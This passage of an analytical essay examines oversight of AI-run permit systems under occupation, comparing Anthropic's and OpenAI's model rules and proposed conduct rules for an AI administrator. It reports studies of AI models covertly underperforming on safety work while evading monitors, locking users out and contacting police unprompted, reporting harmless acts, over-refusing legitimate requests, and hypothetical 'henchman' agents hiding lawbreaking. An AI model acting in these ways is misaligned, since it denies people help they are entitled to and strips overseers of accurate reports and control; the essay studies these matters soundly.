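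*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft had worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. People familiar with the inquiry said it had examined whether those employees' support for the army conflicted with their duties to the company. The head of the Israeli business had left by then, or was about to, and several managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's published summary does not mention any of them.

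The army reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Amazon has been less open than Microsoft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information.

### Regulators in Dublin and The Hague

A European data regulator may be able to inspect what Microsoft refuses to inspect. European data protection law covers companies that store data for others in the EU, wherever the people described in the data live. It lets a regulator demand information, enter premises and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

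In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft, whose European headquarters are in Ireland, over Israeli surveillance data. The commission was assessing the complaint, according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reported that the complaint included images from an internal Microsoft system and that Microsoft whistleblowers were ready to explain the documents to the regulator. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025), the complaint also says that employees alleged the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres.

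Two other groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, petitioned the Dutch regulator on 7 December 2026 about Al-Munasiq, the app through which Palestinians apply for permits. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on leaked logs that Amnesty International's technical specialists reviewed. The groups say the logs show that Microsoft servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer handle monitoring, security and authentication for the app. Permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location. A technical review also found that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, though the groups don't say this tracking has been proven.

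Microsoft replied that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what customers run on its servers, and that it would answer regulators' questions. The Israeli unit that operates the app said it complies fully with national privacy rules. The Irish regulator was waiting for Microsoft's answers about a separate complaint over parts of the app hosted in Ireland. If either regulator examines the servers, it will be able to see much more than Amnesty could in Hebron, but it could order changes only from Microsoft, and only while the data stayed in Europe.

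### What 300 files can prove

Suppose the army that runs Mira's permit office lets inspectors check its refusals. They draw 300 at random, investigate each one and find none that was wrongful. If 1% of all refusals were wrongful, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of files. The total number of refusals hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 files are enough for a whole territory as well as for a town. At two hours a file, one inspector could finish in about 15 weeks.

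If the office refuses 40,000 applications a year, a wrongful refusal rate just under 1% would mean almost 400 wrongful refusals, and the inspectors could still draw a clean sample. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would draw one 22% of the time.

Inspectors who suspect discrimination need to compare groups. Suppose the office refuses 20% of applicants from one village and 10% from another. The number of applications to draw from each village is about

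(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, so about 200 files per group are enough. If the rates were 12% and 10%, the inspectors would need about 3,800 per group, so a small sample can miss modest discrimination. Inspectors can use a gap to decide where to look, but it does not prove discrimination, because the villages may differ in other ways.

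Inspecting a sample of refusals is unreliable if the administrator chooses the files. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 refusals are wrongful. If inspectors draw 300 files at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrongful refusals is about one in 50 trillion. An official who picks the files can take all 300 from the 36,000 justified refusals and get a clean result every time. Even if inspectors draw at random, he can leave files off the list they draw from, and a person turned away at a turnstile may never have had a file.

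Residents can help inspectors check whether the office's list of refusals is complete. If 50 people bring in their refusal notices and five are missing from the list, the list is probably missing about a tenth of refusals. The inspectors should also freeze the list before they draw a sample from it, so that nobody can alter the chosen files.

The result also depends on what "wrongful" means. Inspectors who compared Mira's file with the rule would count her refusal as correct, because the file contains a flag and the rule is to refuse anyone with one. To find the mistake, somebody has to go to her street and ask who lives there.

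### What secrecy protects

Armies object that disclosure helps the people they are looking for. If attackers learn that calls to a foreign number raise a person's risk score, they will use someone else's phone. Files can also expose informers, whose neighbours may kill them. These dangers are real, but they come from disclosing particular rules and names. Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from published figures on how many people the office refused, how many refusals it reversed and how long it keeps data.

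Secret rules also harm innocent people, who cannot avoid suspicion if they do not know what causes it. A Xinjiang farmer who gave up his smartphone to save money could not know that this put him under suspicion.

Inspectors with security clearances can see what the public cannot. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members have access to classified files, reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Without cleared inspectors, the public could not have known whether the secret programme was useful.

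But even that board, which protected American voters, was fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Under foreign rule, inspectors with security clearance would normally be the ruler's own nationals, whom residents have little reason to trust. A neutral state could supply inspectors instead. The Fourth Geneva Convention already lets an occupier approve a protecting power's individual delegates, so there is precedent for vetting foreign inspectors.

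A sealed log can show later inspectors whether anyone has altered the records. Software gives each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If an outside body receives the latest code every day, the army cannot rewrite last month's refusals undetected, and the outside body never needs to see their contents. The log cannot reveal entries that were false from the start or events that nobody recorded. A sealed log would help to settle allegations like the one about evidence in Microsoft's data centres, because deleting an entry would leave a gap in the chain of codes.

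Delayed publication suits rules that go out of date. An army that resets its thresholds every year risks little by publishing the ones it used three years ago. The delay does not help a worker who loses his job this month, so the delay should apply to the details of the rules but not to the error rate.

States have agreed before to inspections that limit military secrecy, at least on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can request an inspection of another. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but the inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter. No state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The main obstacle was probably political, because a government that requests an inspection openly accuses another and may face a request in return.

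### Approving the rule by checking it

An inspector who certifies that the permit office makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of refusals has measured how well it applies the army's rules. The army can then present the certificate as approval of the rules, without anyone lying. In May 2025, Microsoft was open about what it could not see, but its finding of "no evidence" sounded like an acquittal until journalists found what the review had missed.

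Amnesty avoided this problem by refusing to treat accuracy as the standard. It considers the use of facial recognition to identify people in a crowd incompatible with human rights law, however well it works. The drawback is that Amnesty did not ask for the software's miss rate. The army could lower that rate without changing its rules, and fewer residents would then be stuck at the turnstile on their way home.

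The Red Cross takes nearly the opposite approach. When it visits detainees, it examines how their captors treat them and takes no position on why they are detained. This gets its delegates into places where no campaigner could go. It also lets a government point to the visits while holding people who should never have been arrested.

The League of Nations tried inspecting foreign rule after the First World War. Its Permanent Mandates Commission questioned colonial officials about their annual reports, but could not visit the territories, and residents had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The commission accepted the mandates and asked only whether the rulers were administering them properly. The historian Susan Pedersen argued in *The Guardians* (2015) that the system did little to make colonial rule more humane but exposed it to more publicity and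 debate than before. An inspection can therefore weaken a ruler's claim to govern, even if the inspectors accept that claim, if outsiders can read the findings.

An auditor of Mira's permit office could reduce the risk by reporting on the rule as well as its application. The report would give the error rate, who wrote the rule, whether it complies with the Geneva Convention and whether any resident could vote against it. The auditor would need the right to publish all of this together, so that the army could not release only the error rate, and should refuse the job without that right. Residents' own experts should have a say in that decision, because they will still live under the office after the auditor leaves.

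## What AI developers' rules say, and how models behave

If Mira's permit office ran on a general-purpose AI model, the army would write the model's instructions, but the developer would already have trained it to follow some kinds of instruction and refuse others. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, have published long documents on how they want their models to behave. Neither company seems to have had an occupying army in mind, so readers have to work out what the documents imply for Mira.

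### Anthropic's "many hands"

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026 and expects to keep revising. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is addressed to the model and relies mostly on judgement rather than fixed rules. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with a bioweapons attack, and otherwise explains what Claude should weigh.

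Anthropic tells Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power requires, hoping to keep rulers dependent on someone who can refuse. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gain and use power fairly or through fraud and coercion, whether they act openly, and whether elections, courts and a free press can check them.

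The army that governs Mira does badly on coercion, although armies sometimes occupy land lawfully, as Ukraine did in Kursk. Its accountability is harder to judge. If it answers to an elected government, voters, courts and newspapers watch it, but Mira cannot vote and may get little help from the courts. Askell and Carlsmith do not specify that the people under a power must be able to check it themselves, so a model could judge the army either accountable or unaccountable.

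Most of Askell and Carlsmith's examples of illegitimate power concern politics within one state, such as rigging elections, planning a coup, postponing elections indefinitely and ignoring court rulings. Myanmar's military fits several of these. A foreign army fits fewer, because it never owed the residents an election. The closest example is surveilling or persecuting political dissidents or journalists, which Askell and Carlsmith do not limit to citizens. It covers much of what Myanmar's military does at its checkpoints, but hardly covers a welder with an outdated address on file.

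The absolute prohibitions cover only "especially severe and flagrant" attempts to grab power, so Claude would have to use its judgement in an ordinary permit office. Askell and Carlsmith warn that refusing too often has serious downsides, and sick people may need a permit to reach hospital. If Claude objects, they want it to raise its concerns or decline, preferably before it starts work. They advise restraint even when an agent finds evidence of a huge fraud by its own customer, because the agent may lack context, somebody may be deceiving it, and it can repeat a mistake across many conversations. By that reasoning, a Claude agent in the permit office could refuse to process cases but should not secretly approve them.

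Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models. The company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, but does not name them. Since 2025 it has offered American national security agencies a version of Claude called Claude Gov. An army is likely to want a specialised model, and people at its checkpoints could not tell which rules the developer had trained the model on.

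### OpenAI's chain of command

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the company's fixed rules above the instructions of customers who build on the model, and those customers' instructions above users' instructions. The model should not refuse a request unless this chain of command requires it. It must also not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

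OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality for everyone who uses them. The worry is fair, since nobody in Mira's territory elected OpenAI either. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that the model follows the army's instructions unless they break a fixed rule.

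The Model Spec opens with commitments that OpenAI calls red lines. The company promises that nobody will use its models to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that it will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". These promises are not limited to a government's own citizens, and a permit system run on flags looks a lot like targeted exclusion. But the red lines appear in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. The overview can help settle ambiguous cases, but OpenAI mainly has to keep the promises itself, which requires finding out what its customers are doing. Microsoft had a similar ban in its standard terms and learned of the recorded Palestinian calls from a newspaper.

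OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It described changes on teenage users and false premises, among other things, but did not mention the red lines, so they have probably stayed the same.

One of the fixed instructions could help Mira. OpenAI tells its models to keep side effects in proportion to the task, prefer reversible steps, and limit disruption to people who are not users. An agent following this might check the old address before closing her case. But the army defines the task, and if the task is to keep out anyone with a flag, refusing Mira is the intended result, not a side effect.

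### Whether "domestic" includes Mira

OpenAI has a separate document for governments, its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which rules out "mass domestic surveillance". The definition covers a government's surveillance not only of its own population but also of "other people within its jurisdiction".

In human rights law, a state's jurisdiction can extend beyond its borders. On that basis, the International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds Israel in the occupied territories. If OpenAI uses "jurisdiction" in the same sense, its rule protects Palestinians in the West Bank, and Mira. But OpenAI does not define the term, Israel rejects the court's view, and the United States has long argued that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. Even the court's sense of the term does not cover people in a country that a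 foreign state spies on but does not control. Gaza after Israel's withdrawal in 2005 would be a hard case.

The ban also has a gap regardless of location, because it covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, and an occupier can authorise its own collection with a military order. But OpenAI also refuses to let governments infer sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage people, or retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, even if an order permits it.

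Another rule in the same document would help Mira more. OpenAI refuses to support AI that makes a decision by itself, or automatically triggers one, that directly affects a particular person's freedom, safety, rights, legal position or access to essential services. This rule does not include the word "domestic", and it would probably forbid the arrangement in which every flag leads to a refusal. OpenAI also requires human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", which rules out having an official confirm several hundred refusals a day. An army that gave each official half an hour per case could comply and still enforce the same permit rules.

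OpenAI also accepts that decisions about force and privacy should be made by governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. The army's government may well be accountable to its public, but Mira is not part of that public.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was narrower. Its terms for national security customers prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

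| Rule | Whom it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red line on mass surveillance | Everyone | Whether OpenAI finds out |
| OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance | A government's own population and others in its jurisdiction | Whether occupied people count |
| OpenAI's ban on automatic high-stakes decisions | Any identifiable person | How much human judgement is enough |
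| Claude's instruction to refuse illegitimate power | Anyone, if the model judges the power illegitimate | Whose elections and courts count, and which models follow it |
| Anthropic's contract term on surveillance | Americans | Everyone else |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Besides the surveillance limit, the contract ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

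Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, though he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The department replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Its lawyers later argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed its limits. Anthropic said it had no way to do this.

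On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism.

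On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

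Like the customers of Polaroid and Google, the department switched suppliers, and it did not wait for the courts. OpenAI had agreed terms with it around the time of Hegseth's deadline. By September the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That month it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven system.

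Neither Anthropic's terms nor the government's would have protected people under foreign rule. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only Americans, and the government's term, "any lawful use", in practice means any use its own lawyers consider lawful. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

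The dispute also makes it riskier for developers to build limits into a model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the court has widened what can count as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, a government could treat a developer's insistence on conditions as a danger in itself, and other developers are presumably aware of this.

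### Whether models refuse

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios and reports that newer models follow the Model Spec better. The set covers many rules with few examples, so it is a poor guide to what a model would do over thousands of permit cases.

Models that replace people who could refuse orders need to refuse about as often as those people would. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants earned money according to the die rolls they reported, and could have another person or a language model report for them. When told to cheat outright, the models were far more likely than the human agents to obey. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The stakes were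 small, and the gap may have narrowed with newer models.

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests closer to repression. Its 585 harmful requests are set in 34 countries and fall into seven categories, including surveillance and information control. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, gave harmful answers to as many as 97 or 98% of the requests in areas such as propaganda and political manipulation. Mistral-7B is a weak model from 2023, but a ruler who wants an obedient model can choose from many downloadable ones and retrain one to refuse less.

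Models can also intervene when they should not. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to a computer, told it to take initiative and let it discover serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often acted boldly, sometimes locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. Later that year Anthropic tested 14 models from several developers with an automated auditing tool called Petri, and some of the models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Under an occupation the police belong to the army, so a model that reports what it believes is wrongdoing may well report residents to the army.

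There seems to be no published test in which a model runs a permit office under foreign rule. Researchers could easily run one by giving a model the same files twice, once with rules from an elected council and once with identical rules from a foreign army, and comparing how often it declines or raises a concern. As in the comparison of two villages' refusal rates, about 200 files under each set of rules would usually be enough to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20%.

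### Answers that depend on the language

A permit office often needs to know which authority a village belongs to, and a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. For *This Land is Your, My Land* (2024), Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch asked several models multiple-choice questions about who owns each of 251 disputed territories. They asked in the languages of the countries that claim each territory, 49 languages in all, and the models often answered inconsistently. For example, a model might favour China's claim to the Spratly Islands when asked in Chinese and the Philippines' claim when asked in Tagalog. Changing the instructions could strengthen or weaken the effect.

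In a follow-up on 720 questions, Li and other colleagues gave models Wikipedia articles to consult. The models answered more consistently and with less bias when the articles were in several languages rather than only in the language of the question. An office could therefore reduce the problem by supplying documents from both sides, but the army chooses what goes into the system.

Models' answers to questions of fact can also vary with the language of the question. Daniel Kazenwadel and Christoph Steinert asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular air strikes. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were on average 34% lower in the attacker's language. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that models generally favoured democratic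 leaders but gave more positive answers about authoritarian ones when the questions were in Mandarin.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But an occupier's offices are more exposed to the problem than most offices, because officials ask questions in one language and residents appeal in another. A model could tell an officer that a village lies outside the permit zone and tell Mira's cousin that it lies inside. Each would trust the answer, and neither would be likely to see the other's.

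### Objecting by working badly

Both companies would rather have a model decline openly than act behind its user's back, but training does not reliably produce that behavior. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

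The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of these doubts were reasonable, because the tasks included teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during training for reasons OpenAI has not fully traced.

These were coding tasks, so how often a model would do the same with permit files is unknown, but a model with doubts about an occupation could plausibly respond by doing its work badly. The tired officials in Xinjiang did this, and villagers benefited. Bad work could also help residents if the model's job were to find people to arrest, but if its job were to check old addresses before refusing a permit, Mira would lose her job at the shipyard. Neither she nor the army could tell whether the model had objected or made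 a mistake. An open refusal would at least leave a record that an auditor could count, and the army would have to find another model or a person to take over the work.

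## Rules of conduct for an AI administrator, tested on one case

Suppose the army that governs Mira's territory puts an AI agent in charge of its permit office. The agent reads applications, searches the population register, issues or refuses hospital passes and work permits, and keeps the land register. Mira's cousin Tomas, a schoolteacher, organises a peaceful march against the closure of a road. The next morning a colonel instructs the agent to refuse every application from anyone related to Tomas.

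Three of his relatives have open applications. His aunt Lena has cancer and needs a pass to reach a hospital beyond the checkpoint for chemotherapy on Thursday. Mira wants to renew her shipyard permit. His uncle Josip has inherited a field and wants the office to record him as the owner.

The order probably covers more people than the colonel imagines. If every couple in the family had four children, Tomas has 39 relatives who are first cousins or closer: two parents, three siblings, four grandparents, six aunts and uncles and 24 cousins. A clerk would know a few of them and could claim not to know the rest. The agent can find all 39 in seconds, because officials recorded every household at registration. If the army gave the same order for thirty organisers, it could shut out more than 1,100 people.

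The table shows what the agent would decide under five different rules. The colonel can still overrule it by hand.

| Rule | Lena's hospital pass | Mira's work permit | Josip's field | The colonel's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the army | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Carries it out |
| Obey the law | Issues | Renews, unless there is a lawful ground that concerns Mira herself | Records the inheritance under pre-war law | Rejects it as a collective penalty |
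| Refuse any ruler without consent | Leaves it unprocessed | Leaves it unprocessed | Leaves it unprocessed | Rejects it with all other work |
| Act as the residents' trustee | Issues, and keeps her diagnosis private | Renews, and corrects her file | Records it and gives him a copy | Rejects it because it harms people in the agent's care |
| Meet urgent needs, refuse grave harm | Issues before anything else | Renews | Records it and keeps the earlier entries | Rejects it as punishment of relatives |

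### Obey the army

If the agent follows orders exactly, it is clear who decided. A journalist or a later tribunal could trace all 39 refusals to the colonel, whereas if the agent used its own judgement, he could blame the software. He may also have information the agent lacks, for example that soldiers found a rifle in Josip's barn. And on most days nobody gives an order like this one, so an obedient agent gets people to hospital quickly.

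But tracing the refusals to the colonel helps Lena only if she can turn to someone who can question him, and she can't. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal, the person or body they work for, and break the law whenever that helps the principal and they expect to get away with it. A henchman might even hide its lawbreaking from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. Human officials have to worry about being prosecuted or sued themselves, but a henchman only has to consider the trouble its principal might get into.

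In one of their examples, a prisoner is rude to a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's daily medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States he could sue the warden. If an AI agent running the prison had done the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a person in law, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. Lena could probably not have sued the colonel anyway, but under an AI administrator she loses the chance that a clerk would stamp her pass and say nothing.

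Obedience can also affect the family's side of the application, for example if Mira asks the assistant on her phone how to get her aunt past the checkpoint. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations from seven model families on requests like this. Simulated users asked for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by a body with no right to impose them, and the models refused 75.4% of the time. They usually discussed why the rule might not deserve compliance, but this rarely led them to help.

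Pattison and colleagues had filtered out cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, and models refused even when a helpful answer required no dangerous knowledge. The rules came from landlords and schools as well as governments, so the figure doesn't measure how often models refuse people under occupation. Newer models may also do better. Models differed, so whether Mira gets help may depend on which assistant came with her phone. When a simulated journalist asked for help evading an authoritarian government's censorship, one model gave useful advice and another refused.

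### Obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law, above all when they do government work. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Nobody would have to translate statutes into code, because models can already read laws in ordinary language. The law would place duties on the agent without giving it rights, which Hernandez Delgado calls the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Where the stakes are high, a government might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

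This rule handles the colonel's order well. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective penalties and the punishment of protected persons for what someone else did. The army's own government ratified the Convention, so the colonel cannot object that a software company invented the rule.

How the agent should treat less blatantly illegal orders depends on who interprets the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own reading, but worry that it might act on eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they apply state law on a point the state's courts haven't settled. The agent would have to disregard illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding a government are unlikely ever to reach a court.

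Under occupation, it is also unclear which court's rulings the agent should predict. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that Israel's barrier was unlawful wherever it ran inside the West Bank, while Israel's High Court has judged it section by section. An agent predicting the International Court's rulings might refuse to run the permit system for farmland behind the barrier, while one predicting the High Court's would probably run most of it. A model trained on past rulings could also classify nearly any security refusal based on secret evidence as legal, because the occupier's courts nearly always uphold such refusals.

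The army can supply its own interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether law-following agents would intrude on the American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and leave the question open. The colonel's legal adviser could write a memo stating that kinship is evidence of individual risk, and reissue the order without the word "related". If the agent defers to the memo, Lena still misses her chemotherapy, and the army can cite the memo as justification. O'Keefe and colleagues also fear that a single judge could change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggest a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country. The equivalent for Mira's territory would be a panel the army did not choose, perhaps with local judges and lawyers from a neutral state.

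O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own values largely because, in a republic, the people's representatives enact it. Nobody in Mira's territory elected the colonel, so this reason doesn't apply to his decrees, though it does apply to the pre-war law if an elected parliament passed it. The occupier must also generally leave that law in force. Their argument therefore supports an agent that follows the territory's own law and the Geneva Convention and treats military decrees with suspicion.

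Nobody can yet show that an agent would do this reliably. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law while carrying out harmless requests, but it does not cover tasks with several connected steps, and every permit decision is such a task. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks do not meet public sector requirements. Compliance with the law of war is even harder to show. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that its proportionality rule depends on "military advantage", which people have argued no abstract calculation can settle. The ban on punishing relatives is much easier to test. Testers could give the agent pairs of files identical except that one applicant in each pair is Tomas's cousin.

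### Refuse any ruler without consent

An agent that refuses to work for a ruler the governed never authorised doesn't need to predict how any court would rule. It doesn't help the army get by with fewer people, and it provides no good service that people could mistake for proof of the army's right to govern. The rule also protects against gradual compromise, since an agent that handles hospital passes this year may well be revising land titles in three years.

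The rule needs some limits. If it required every individual's consent, the agent couldn't work for the Dutch tax office either. If it required only collective authorisation, the agent would still have had to refuse to work for the UN mission in Kosovo, which many residents welcomed.

The greatest difficulty is who issues the hospital passes instead, and something close to a test took place in 2020. On 19 May the Palestinian Authority renounced its agreements with Israel in response to Israel's plan to annex parts of the West Bank. It then halted nearly all contact, including forwarding patients' permit applications to the Israeli authorities. OCHA's *End of Palestinian Authority Coordination with Israel in Response to Annexation Threat* describes two babies from Gaza with heart problems who died in June before they could reach hospital. Omar Yaghi was eight months old. His uncle told The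 National that the family lost his 24 May surgery date when coordination stopped. Human rights groups got him a new date, but he died three days before it. Anwar Harb was nine days old. Israel approved his transfer the day he died, but the hospital could not arrange an ambulance in time. Nobody can know whether either baby would have survived with prompt treatment.

Others filled the gap slowly. A rights group in Gaza got a 64-year-old woman with lymphoma her permit on the day of her transplant. The group stopped helping two days later, after Israeli media portrayed it as taking over the Authority's role. Two and a half months after the Authority stopped, The Times of Israel's *With PA coordination halted, sick Gazans still have no mechanism* reported that there was still no quick way to handle urgent cases, and that Israel was reportedly approving only half of emergency requests. The World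 Health Organization (WHO) began a temporary scheme on 6 September, 110 days after the Authority's announcement.

Patients in the West Bank had been making more than 7,000 applications a month. They now had to apply to the Israeli authorities in person or through the army's phone app, which Israel was promoting. OCHA reported that nobody was overseeing the process any longer and that there were few ways to count rejected applications or help people appeal. The Authority's refusal had pushed patients into closer contact with the army and its software. Israel shelved the annexation in August as part of a deal with the United Arab Emirates, so it is hard to credit the refusal with that.

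If an AI agent refused, it would probably do less harm than the Authority did, and less good, because the army could install another model in an afternoon or put clerks back at the desks. The agent would do much more harm if it stopped after running the office for five years, because nobody else might remember how to run it, so the best time to refuse is before starting.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a milder alternative, banning or severely restricting governments' use of AI agents. They doubt this is wise because citizens would lose faster services and governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. Both reasons are weaker in Mira's territory, where the army's job is to supervise residents, not AI companies, though Lena would still want her pass quickly.

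### Act as the residents' trustee

Trustees and doctors are a promising model for an AI agent whose applicants never authorised it, because they owe duties to people who may never have chosen them. A child does not appoint the trustee of her inheritance, and an unconscious patient does not hire the surgeon. A prison doctor works for the prison but has to treat the prisoner as a patient, and the UN's 1982 principles of medical ethics forbid doctors to certify prisoners as fit for unlawful punishment that could harm their health.

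An agent acting as a trustee would ask questions that an obedient one has no reason to ask. In June 2020, a one-year-old from Gaza called Osama needed urgent treatment for leukaemia in East Jerusalem. His mother was still breastfeeding him, but his grandmother went with him because older people pass the security check more easily. Hospital staff said he was severely distressed for days. A trustee would first have asked who he needed with him.

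Participants at a workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe suggested giving AI systems duties to a very broad group, even "the general public". They thought an agent balancing such duties might do better than one that only follows the law. In Mira's territory, such an agent would owe something to Lena, to the army and to the passengers on a bus that somebody might bomb. Trustees normally have to avoid serving people with conflicting interests, so the analogy with trustees gives little guidance on how to weigh those interests.

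Trusteeship also has a bad history. The League of Nations called the government of former German and Ottoman territories "a sacred trust of civilisation", and used the idea to justify foreign rule over people it considered unable to govern themselves. An agent that took the role of trustee too seriously might decide that the journey would exhaust Lena, and so keep her at home for her own good.

Humanitarian agencies partly avoid this by making fewer decisions. They help people according to need, take no side in the conflict and try to stay independent of every government. Under the temporary scheme, doctors in Gaza identified patients, the health ministry approved referrals, and WHO mainly passed the documents between the two sides.

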